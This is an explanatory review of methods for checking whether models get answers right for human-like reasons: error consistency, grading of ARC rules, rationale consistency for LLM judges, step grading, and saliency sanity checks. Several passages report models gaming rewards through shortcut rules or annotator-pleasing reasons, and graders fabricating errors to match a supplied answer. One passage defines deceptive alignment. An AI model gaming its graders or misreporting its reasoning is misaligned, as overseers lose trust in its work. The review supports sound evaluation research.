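The second study was about language models. If a model is asked where a Canadian ski resort is, "Alberta" and "Canada" are both correct. An existing benchmark compares the probability of one specific answer with that of one general answer. Boggust and colleagues instead placed all the possible answers in WordNet's hierarchy of concepts, which had more than 1,500 concepts on nine levels for professions. They showed the results for five early language models to three specialists. In one case, the benchmark would have marked a model wrong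 for answering "photographer" when the person was a composer, but all of the model's probability was on kinds of artist, so it was right at a more general level. One specialist suggested having models answer with the most specific category whose total probability passes a threshold. Another was surprised by the high co-confusion between lawyers and painters, and suspected that the training data was the cause.

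The wider comparison also changed the scores. On questions about locations, BERT-large preferred the benchmark's specific answer to its general one 42% of the time, but this rose to 97% when the researchers compared the specific answer and everything below it with everything above it. They conclude that language models strongly prefer specific answers, but GPT-2 fell from 48% to 45% on the same questions. The size of the sets may also matter, since a set with more words has more chances to contain a high probability. Preferring specific answers didn't make the models right. On professions, BERT-large's highest-ranked correct answer, at any level, ranked above every incorrect profession only about 1% of the time.

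The third study examined medical records rather than a model. Two medical coders and two managers of disease classifications reviewed 3,372 notes on hospital stays, along with the disease and procedure codes that staff had assigned to them. Developers often train models on these records, so any habits in the coding may reappear in the models. The category tree was the ninth edition of the international disease classification, which has 21,116 entries. The experts saw many codes for heart disease and diabetes but few for pregnancy and childbirth, and worried that a model trained on the records would do badly in a maternity clinic. They accepted that codes for diabetes and high blood pressure often occurred together, because the conditions do. They objected to the number of codes for "other and unspecified" diseases, since a good coder asks the doctor for the missing detail. These codes were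 common partly because the classification includes so many of them.

These studies show that specialists can use the method to find things worth investigating. Only seven people took part in the two expert studies, in interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, and nobody tested whether they would have found the same problems with another method.

### Whether confusion reveals a model's categories

The method assumes that the concepts a model confuses are close together in the categories it has learned, but the model may confuse them because they look alike. A network that compared only colours and outlines would also confuse oaks with maples, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that it had learned the category "trees". Whales and sharks are a better test because they look alike but belong to different categories. The CIFAR-100 network split its probability between sharks, whales and dolphins, as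 one would expect if it went by appearance. Boggust and colleagues suggest that such a network may need a category tree based on visual similarity, unless the task depends on biology. But an evaluator who rewrites the tree to fit the model can no longer use the same results as evidence that the model's categories are sound.

The breadth of the categories also affects the score. At the top of the tree, where everything is one category, any model's entropy falls to zero. A simple baseline would be to assign the classes at random to categories of the same sizes and measure the fall in entropy again. Individual items can also mislead, since a model can reasonably split its probability between "elephant" and "mushroom" when a photograph shows both.

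For a release decision, the method's most serious limit, which Boggust and colleagues acknowledge, is that it can't assess a model that is confidently correct. A classifier that detects benign lesions by their stickers may be certain and right about every one of them. There would be no uncertainty to analyse, and two classes would be too few to form a meaningful tree. A good abstraction match therefore can't rule out a shortcut. The method is mainly useful for sorting the mistakes of models with many possible answers, so that evaluators can start with the strangest ones.

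### Whether the model and people fail on the same items

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed a way to compare mistakes without a category tree. Its measure, error consistency, uses only whether each answer was right or wrong. If a model and a person work in the same way, they should find the same items hard.

Two accurate observers will agree on most items by chance, so the measure applies Cohen's kappa to their right and wrong answers. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, chance agreement is

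*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 photographs, a person is right on 90, and both are right or both are wrong on 80.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 75 | 5 |
| Model wrong | 15 | 5 |

Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. Both were wrong on five photographs, compared with the two expected by chance.

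*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers a more intuitive way to read kappa. It imagines that one observer copies some of the other's answers and answers the rest independently. When the two are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of answers that would have to be copied to produce the observed agreement. When their accuracies differ, the share needs a correction. By the paper's formula, the model in the example behaves as if it had copied a third of the person's answers.

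Unequal accuracy also limits how high kappa can go. Even if the model had failed on all ten photographs that the person got wrong, the two would have agreed on only 90, and kappa would have been 0.62. Kappa is 0 if only one observer makes mistakes, however many, and undefined if neither does. Error consistency therefore becomes less informative as models approach perfect scores.

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 standard image networks and with CORnet-S, a network inspired by the brain. In the largest experiment, each observer classified 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

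| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| ResNet-50 (a standard network) and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S's developers had called it the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects, but it made almost the same mistakes as an ordinary network. More accurate networks made more human-like mistakes on silhouettes, but not on the shape-and-texture images or line drawings.

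A low kappa is stronger evidence that two observers use different methods than a high kappa is that they use the same one. If their mistakes are unrelated, they are probably not solving the task in the same way. But shared mistakes don't prove a shared method. For example, two sorting programs can use different procedures and always produce the same list. People and models would also both make mistakes on a blurred photograph, whatever each relied on.

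The measure is noisy too. Klein and colleagues calculate that even with 400 items, the 95% confidence interval for kappa spans about 0.2. When they reanalysed a comparison of 52 image models with people, the gap between people and models remained, but every model's interval overlapped with that of its neighbour in the ranking. They recommend at least 1,000 items per observer and an accuracy near 75%. A rise in kappa from 0.20 to 0.25 on a few hundred images is therefore very weak evidence that a new version of a model is "more human-like".

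Since 2020, image models have become much more accurate without clearly becoming more human-like. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 models and 19 people on unusually distorted photographs, such as one rebuilt as a mosaic of other pictures. The best models matched or beat the best people on most distortions, but their error consistency with people still ranged from about 0 to 0.4, similar to the range for older models.

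A hospital may not want a high kappa. Human-like mistakes are easier to anticipate, but a model that makes the same mistakes as a person is less useful as a second reader. In the example of 100 photographs, suppose the person judges each one without seeing the model's answer, and a specialist looks into every disagreement. Five mistakes get through because the person and the model both made them. If their mistakes were unrelated, only two would get through.

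### Language models and people

Language models that reason at length before answering seem to share some of people's difficulties. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 160 short puzzles to seven reasoning models and to 120 people, who each got 40. Each puzzle describes two events, and the solver chooses which of two explanations better connects them. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The intended explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the alternative is that he jumped up in front of everyone.

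People were right 82.5% of the time on the puzzles that the model DeepSeek-R1 solved, and 47.8% on those it got wrong. Across all the puzzles, the share of models that solved a puzzle correlated with the share of people who did (*r* = 0.67, after allowing for length). The models also tended to write longer reasoning on puzzles that took people more time, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.55. Arthur argues that models which had memorised the answers would be unlikely to fail on the same puzzles as people, and takes the pattern as a sign that these models were reasoning.

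Faulty puzzles could produce the same pattern. With two options, 47.8% is close to chance, which suggests that the official answer to some of these puzzles is no better than the other one. People's overall accuracy of 78.8% implies that DeepSeek-R1 failed on only about 17 puzzles, so a few faulty ones would matter. Someone would have to check those puzzles before counting the shared failures as evidence of shared reasoning.

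The results are different for exam questions. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used which of 21 language models got each question right to estimate how hard it was for them, then compared these estimates with results from real students.

| Exam | Correlation with difficulty for students | Share of students' hardest third that over 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|
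| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32.2% |

The correlation is lowest on the medical exam partly because the models rarely failed. More than 90% of them solved three quarters of its questions, which leaves little variation to compare with the students' results. For a release decision, the questions that students found easy matter more, since users would be least prepared for failures there. On each exam, half or more of the models failed on at most 1.3% of those questions. This is reassuring about exam questions, but it describes the models as a group, and any one of them may have its own gaps.

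What people find difficult does not reliably predict where a given model will fail. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that how closely models and people agree on the order of difficulty of questions varies widely across subjects and tests. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of automatic short-answer marking, found that disagreement between human markers did not reliably predict which questions language models would mark badly.

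Stronger models can also solve many of the items that people fail, while still doing worse on them than on the items people solve. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) tested models on 200 Dutch puzzles, each with three clues to a single word. The word *advocaat*, for instance, is a lawyer, a drink similar to eggnog and the surname of a football coach. Three people attempted every puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.3% of the puzzles that all three had solved and 72.5% of those that none of them had. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, solved 55.8% and 21.3%, respectively.

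van Noord and Voors also read the wrong answers. Of the 28 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol that the scoring program had marked wrong, 16 fitted one or two of the clues, as did 31 of the 79 from the best person to attempt the whole test. Three of the model's 28 turned out to be correct words that the puzzle-makers hadn't thought of. The small Dutch model Fietje more often failed in ways that the person never did. It repeated part of a clue 41 times and gave 21 answers that fitted none of the clues.

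## Grading the reasons that language models give

Language models can state reasons for their answers, and graders can compare these with the reasons people give. A stated reason may not be the one that produced the answer, and checking whether it is requires a separate test. The comparison is useful even without that test, because some correct answers come with reasons that are plainly wrong.

### Rules for grid puzzles

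The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a collection of puzzles made of small grids of coloured cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is an easier collection in the same format, with 480 test grids covering 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

The usual score counts only whether the final grid is right. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) also asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the rule behind it. They obtained rules that people had written in an earlier study as well. The models received each grid either as an image or as text, with the digits 0 to 9 standing for colours.

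The researchers sorted the rules into three classes. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and each model's rule fell into a different class.

| Class | Fits the examples | Uses the intended concept | Rule for this puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-intended | Yes | Yes | Remove the top and bottom coloured regions (Claude) |
| Correct-unintended | Yes | No | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two (Gemini) |
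| Incorrect | No | No | Remove all the smallest shapes (o3) |

Gemini's rule led to a wrong grid, but unintended rules often lead to the right one. In another puzzle, the solver had to pick out the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the second smallest of the digits that appeared least often. This fitted the examples and happened to give the correct grid, but the digits are arbitrary labels for the colours, so renumbering them could have changed the answer. In a puzzle about which shape lies at the bottom of a stack, Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the box around it. That also fitted the examples, but it would fail if the bottom shape were dense.

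Grading such rules takes judgement. One member of the team classified each rule and another reviewed the classification. To check reliability, four annotators independently classified 192 rules. Pairs of annotators agreed on an average of 84.8% of them, with a kappa of 0.70.

The main results are for models that received text and could run Python code. The last four columns divide the correct grids by the kind of rule that came with them.

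| Solver | Grids correct | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The model o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. Unintended rules account for nearly all of that difference.

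The figure for people is uncertain because graders could not classify almost a fifth of the rules people gave. Leaving those out raises the 7% to about 9%. Counting them all as bad rules would raise it to 26%, about the same as o3's. It is unlikely that all of them were bad, since many were probably just missing or badly written, but the true figure could lie somewhere in between. The earlier study also collected no rules from people whose grids were wrong, and people solved the puzzles as pictures, so they had no digits to exploit. Beger and colleagues accept that people given the text version might take some of the same shortcuts, but they object to treating a high score on that version as proof of humanlike abstraction.

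Grading the rules that models state can also change how the models compare. In a smaller experiment, the researchers ran each model three times on 48 test grids, without Python. o3 got 74.3% of the grids right and Claude 61.1%, but they stated the intended rule almost equally often (59.9% and 59.0%). Claude's accuracy was lower partly because it often returned grids in a format that the scoring program rejected. Each model's rule got the same grade on all three runs for only about 55% of the grids, so the grades describe a model's general habits better than its method on any one puzzle.

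With images, accuracy had the opposite fault.

| Model | Grids correct | Intended rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |

Gemini stated the intended rule four times as often as it produced the right grid. The models frequently misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place, and one wrong cell is enough to fail. Accuracy therefore understated how well they could find the rule. An evaluator who saw only the accuracy might try to improve the model's reasoning when its vision was the larger problem.

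### Newer models and larger puzzle sets

Newer models have scored far higher on the related ARC-AGI tests. In 2025, o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Chollet and colleagues' paper of that name. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Beger and colleagues did not grade the newer models' rules, so the 27% does not cover them.

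Beger and colleagues ran one small test on GPT-5.2, a model released after o3. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "#", which leaves every puzzle logically the same. Accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 fell from about 79% to 65%, averaged over two runs, and on ARC-AGI-2 from 23% to 15%. They infer that the model had adapted too closely to the digits and may have been exploiting them. Strings of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would distinguish the two explanations, because it keeps the familiar format but breaks any rule that depends on the size of a number.

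Grading rules by hand is slow, so some of the same researchers looked for an automatic alternative. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether a model could use the rule of an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in five ways:

- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether other pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new pair that does
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid

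Computer programs grade all five tests. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles on the ordinary task but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that passed each test 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time if its failures were unrelated. A more telling result is that models often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program. On 50 new handmade puzzles, the models passed all five tests 1% to 8% of the time. The researchers did not give people the same five tests, so nobody knows how much people's scores would drop.

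Another approach is to test the same rule on more grids, since a shortcut that works on one grid may fail on the next. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates new puzzles for ConceptARC's 16 concepts. The collection, ConceptARC-100, has 1,600 puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. They checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

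The tests covered only models whose weights anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%. It did well on puzzles about the centre of a grid (83%) and badly on those about order (40%), sameness (36%) and counting (33%).

A model can have the right rule and still fail some of the ten grids. A solver who always knew the rule but made a copying error in one grid in 20 would get all ten right only 60% of the time. The study did not grade stated rules, which would have helped to separate wrong rules from copying errors. It did examine the models' activations. In Qwen3.5-27B, these tended to be similar for puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object. Given two random puzzles, only one of which shared its operation with a third, the one that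 shared it had activations closer to the third's 73% of the time. The figure was 64.5% for puzzles that shared one of ConceptARC's concepts, and chance would give 50%. The model's grouping thus followed the operations more closely than the puzzle-makers' intended concepts. Mondorf and colleagues note that they have not shown that the model uses this grouping to solve puzzles.

### Reasons for preferring one answer to another

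Many judgements rest on several reasons at once, unlike a grid puzzle, which has one intended rule. Developers often use a language model as a judge that reads two answers to the same request, lists reasons and picks the better answer. They then use its verdicts as rewards when training other models. If the judge picks the right answer for bad reasons, the models trained on its verdicts can learn its habits.

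*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score called rationale consistency, the share of people's reasons that a judge model also gives. The researchers started with requests that each had two answers, an expert's preference between them and the expert's explanation. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points and dropped vague ones. The researchers kept the cases with three to seven points and checked 93 of the splits by hand.

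The judge under test lists its five most important reasons. Their procedure, MetaJudge, then has another language model compare every human reason *i* with every reason *j* from the judge and give the pair a score *s*ᵢⱼ between 0 (no match) and 1 (a full match, including the evidence). Each reason may belong to only one pair. MetaJudge looks for the pairing with the highest total, *S*, and divides by the number of human reasons, *n*. Over *N* cases,

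RC = (1/*N*) Σ *S*/*n*.

Each reason can be part of only one pair. Otherwise, a judge could write "B follows the instructions better" and get credit for every instruction that A broke.

In one case, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips, with the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress. The expert preferred answer B and gave four reasons:

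- A never names the product
- A uses hashtags, which do not suit an advertisement
- A goes over the limit
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance

Both o3 and the smaller o3-mini also chose B. o3 pointed out the missing name, the broken limit and B's omission, so it scored 3/4. o3-mini's reasons were that B had "Under 100 Characters" in its heading, used emoji and labelled its options clearly. None of these matched, so o3-mini scored 0/4. The first reason is the most worrying, because an answer that broke the limit could have the same heading.

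The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy but was substantially less consistent. Wang and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment", but in AI safety the term normally means that a model with aims of its own behaves well during training so that its developers will not change those aims. A judge that relies on emoji is using a shortcut, and the study gives no evidence that it is hiding anything.

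The scores barely changed when a different language model did the matching (*R*² = 0.983). The ranking of the judges was also similar on a second set of 207 creative-writing cases with different annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85). The measure is therefore stable, but a score of 0.4 is still hard to interpret, because two experts who prefer the same answer may list different reasons, just as two annotators may mark different words in a review. The natural comparison is the score that a second expert's list would get against the first. The format also limits the maximum score, since a judge that gives five reasons can score at most 5/7 against an expert who gives seven. Bad reasons don't lower the score, so a judge with three good reasons and two absurd ones gets the same result as a judge with three good reasons and two harmless extras.

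### Training a judge on its reasons

Wang and colleagues then used the measure to train two judges based on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The reward was the product of two parts. One was 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, so good reasons earned nothing if the verdict was wrong. The other was average precision, which favours judges that put the matching reasons first:

AP = (1/*n*) Σ *P*ₖ,

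where the sum runs over the positions *k* that hold a matching reason, and *P*ₖ is the share of the first *k* reasons that match. Suppose the expert gave four reasons and the judge matched two. If they are the judge's first two, AP is (1 + 1)/4, or 0.50. If they are its fourth and fifth, AP is (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with a reward for the verdict alone. On two outside tests of judging, the smaller model averaged 82.9% with the combined reward and 76.8% with the verdict reward. The larger model averaged 84.6% and 80.3%. A language model trained with verdicts from the larger combined-reward judge scored 69% on creative writing, compared with 62% for one trained with verdicts from the larger verdict-only judge.

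Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The share that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When training rewarded both verdicts and reasons, this share fell to almost zero. Rewarding the reasons alone also failed, because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

Once developers train on a score, a rise in the score becomes weaker evidence of better judgement. The results suggest that the judge partly learned to notice real flaws and partly learned what these particular annotators like to mention.

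| Training | Consistency, same kind of cases | Consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Verdict only | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Verdict and reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 |

The combined reward raised consistency by 0.121 on cases like those in training, but by only 0.014 on creative writing with other annotators. Most of the gain therefore did not carry over, although the combined reward prevented the fall that came with verdict-only training. The higher accuracy on the two outside tests is better evidence of real improvement, because the rewards did not come from those tests.

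The score can still be useful after such training if evaluators withhold some of the material from the developers. They would need reasons from annotators who did not contribute to the training data, on kinds of request that were absent from the judge's training. They should also use a different model for the matching, as Wang and colleagues did, in case the judge has learned to write reasons that the first model scores highly. Even then, a judge could learn to give good reasons for a verdict it reached in some other way.

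### Grading solutions step by step

When a model solves a problem in several steps, the graders can look for the first step that fails. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, gives the example of a model asked for 15% of 80. It multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, writes that the result is 12, and is right. (80 × 0.2 is 16, so two mistakes cancelled out.)

Advani collected 10,734 solutions from three small models that can run on ordinary computers. Three larger language models graded each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and the majority decided. The average over the steps is the Reasoning Integrity Score. Advani called a solution flawed if it scored below 0.8. These are the shares of correct answers with flawed reasoning:

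| Task | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| Arithmetic problems | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% |
| Average | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% |

These figures would alarm anyone planning to let these models act on their own, but they depend heavily on the scoring. Because the score is an average over steps, a ten-step solution with one completely wrong step gets 0.9 and passes, while a two-step solution with one partly flawed step gets 0.75 and fails. Advani acknowledges that averaging can miss failures of the solution as a whole. The graders are three language models, and their agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.657 on 500 steps) would not reveal any shared tendency to be too strict.

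Stronger models seem to have the problem less often, even on much harder questions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 very difficult physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a reasoning error. The two studies defined errors differently, so the gap between 16% and 50–69% is only a rough guide. The physics study counted any false statement as an error, even if the answer didn't depend on it, but did not count gaps in the argument.

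Its labels also show that this grading is hard for experts. In a pilot, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step went wrong first. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 solutions that reached the correct answer but contained an error. The reviewers also found that 16 of the 99 questions they had examined closely had a reference answer that was wrong or physically impossible, so a model that reasoned correctly on those questions would have lost marks.

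### How automatic graders go wrong

Developers mostly rely on language models to grade solutions because experts are too slow to read them all. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these graders notice flawed reasoning behind a correct answer. In its example, a solver asked for the area of a circle of radius 2 uses the formula for the circumference, 2π*r*, and gets 4π. The answer is correct, but the formula for the area, π*r*², gives the same number only when the radius is 2.

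For the benchmark, 18 experts labelled about 2,530 solutions to university problems in science, mathematics and engineering. In 17% of them, the answer was right but the working was wrong. This rate does not apply to ordinary solutions, because the benchmark includes only those on which the model GPT-OSS-120B gave conflicting verdicts when asked eight times.

The best grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right about the whole solution 88.6% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B was right 81.6% of the time. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a grader that ignored the working but always judged the final answer correctly would score 83%. It would be wrong only on the 17% of solutions that had a correct answer but flawed working. Results on that 17% are more informative. Four models built specially for grading detected between 5% and 12% of these flawed solutions, and GPT-OSS-120B detected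 46%. The last figure is somewhat unfair, because the solutions were chosen for making GPT-OSS-120B waver.

Weak graders also affect the models trained with them. Wang, Guo and colleagues rewarded a model only if GPT-OSS-120B approved both its answer and its working. The model averaged 41.7% over seven tests, compared with 37.1% when the reward depended only on the answer. A larger model's average rose from 43.2% to 47.1%, although its score on one of the seven tests fell from 41% to 32%.

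Yeadon and colleagues had eight models grade the physics solutions with and without the correct answer. Having the answer raised the graders' balanced accuracy from 0.64 to 0.80 and helped them catch many more of the solutions with wrong answers. But they got no better at finding errors behind correct answers, and may have become slightly worse. In a further test with seven of the graders, the researchers lied about the answer. When they told graders that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the share of those solutions flagged fell by 66 percentage points. When they presented a wrong answer as correct for a sound solution, the share flagged rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the grader placed the supposed error at a step in the middle of a sound argument. The graders were largely comparing the solution's answer with the one they were given, then finding an error to explain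 any mismatch.

The opposite mistake is to reject sound working because it looks unfamiliar. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, tested this with equations so simple that a program could verify every step. For 4*x* + 7 = 2*x* − 5, most people would subtract 2*x* from both sides, get 2*x* + 7 = −5, then 2*x* = −12 and *x* = −6. An unusual solution doubles both sides first, giving 8*x* + 14 = 4*x* − 10, then 4*x* = −24 and again *x* = −6. The detour is pointless but valid. These are the shares of valid solutions that three models rejected:

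| Grader | Usual solutions rejected | Unusual solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.7% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.1% | 83.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 7.8% | 85.3% |

A solver with an original method would do badly with any of these graders, as AlphaZero would have if its moves had been graded against a list of accepted chess principles. Phi-4-Reasoning improved after training on examples with explanations polished by another model. It accepted 94% of the unusual valid solutions and still caught nearly all the flawed ones. After plainer training, it accepted 97.5% of the unusual valid solutions, but also 65% of the unusual solutions that led to a wrong answer. Taking a majority vote over seven attempts made the untrained GPT-OSS 20B worse, since voting removes random mistakes but not a consistent bias. Mazdarani and Toxtli point out that linear equations are a narrow test, and graders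 may behave differently on proofs or medical arguments.

Human solutions are an imperfect standard for checking a grader, because people's written reasoning also contains mistakes. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examined 39 human-written derivation steps that had failed an automatic logic check. In 21 of them, the person had reasoned wrongly. The other failures came from errors in translating the step into formal logic (11) or in the dataset's annotations (7).

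An evaluator who has measured a grader's mistakes can partly correct for them. Suppose the grader flags a share *c* of the flawed solutions and, wrongly, a share *f* of the sound ones. If the true share of flawed solutions is *p*, the grader will flag

*q* = *cp* + *f*(1 − *p*), so that *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

In Advani's table, graders flagged an average of 58% of solutions as flawed. If those graders caught 90% of the flawed solutions and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones, the true share of flawed solutions would be 60%. If they wrongly flagged 30%, it would be 47%, and if they wrongly flagged half, it would be 20%. Both rates have to be measured on solutions like the ones under test, because GPT-OSS 20B's false rejection rate rose from under 2% to 76% when only the style of the working changed.

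## Checking that the measured reason is the one the model used

Most of the scores described so far compare people's reasons with an explanation of the model, such as a heatmap, a concept score or a written reason. If the explanation is false, we can't learn anything about the model from a good score, however careful the annotators and graders were.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations that researchers often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what determined the model's output. An explanation can have one without the other. For example, developers can train a second program on human-written reasons and use it to attach a reason to each of the model's answers. Those reasons will sound human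 regardless of how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about cases where someone believes that a plausible but unfaithful explanation describes how the model works, such as a judge reading an explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because they would need to know already how the model works, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgements and human labels kept out of tests of faithfulness. They also warn that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. In their invented example, a heatmap highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these heatmaps because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights wouldn't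 show what the model based its decisions on.

This also means that evaluators need to choose a saliency method with tests that do not use the human reference. In the brain tumour study mentioned earlier, the same model's overlap with radiologists' marks was 86% with Grad-CAM and 35% with another method. If an evaluator chose Grad-CAM because it agreed best with the radiologists, citing the 86% as evidence that the model relies on tumours would be circular, because the evaluator had selected the method for producing that result. In the extreme case, a "saliency method" could ignore the model and run a separate program that outlines the lesion. Its overlap scores would be excellent for every model, including Model B from the first section, which labels any lesion with a sticker benign.

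### Randomising the model's weights

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, so they contain everything the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map of what a network has learned to rely on should change if someone destroys the weights. The main version of their test works like this:

1. Compute the saliency map of an image for the trained network.
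2. Replace the weights in the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue layer by layer until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original, for instance by the rank correlation between the pixels' saliency values.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed the same even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces the outlines in any picture without a trained model. Such maps can seem convincing because the outlines often belong to the object a person would mark.

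Some other methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values. In a standard picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are 0, so the product is 0 there whatever the weights are, and the shape of the digit remains visible. After randomisation, the maps from these methods still resembled the originals, but their signs, which distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, were unrelated to the original signs. Someone comparing the maps by eye could easily have missed this.

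Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training images. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the networks had used its shape to reach their answers.

If a map does not change when the model's weights change, evaluators should not use it to find out what the model relies on. If it does change, they know only that it depends on the weights in some way, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would also pass this check. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore describes the check as a necessary condition.

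The result can also depend on the pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient method both passed the check on these pictures, so the check gave no reason to prefer either. When a picture has a single object on an empty background, a good map and an edge detector's output may be hard to tell apart, because both may show that object.

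### Removing the features said to matter

If an explanation is faithful, deleting the features it highlights should change the model's output. DeYoung and colleagues use two measures of faithfulness for text. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. Comprehensiveness is how much that probability drops when the highlighted words are deleted. If it drops to 0.40, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Sufficiency is how much the probability drops when only the highlighted words are kept. If it drops to 0.85, sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A faithful explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score.

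Deleting words from a review or greying out patches of a photograph produces an input unlike anything in the training data, so the model may fail because the input is strange, even if the deleted parts were unimportant. To address this, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, computed a saliency map for every training and test image and replaced the most salient pixels with the average colour. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered images and measured its accuracy, which should fall further when the saliency method is better.

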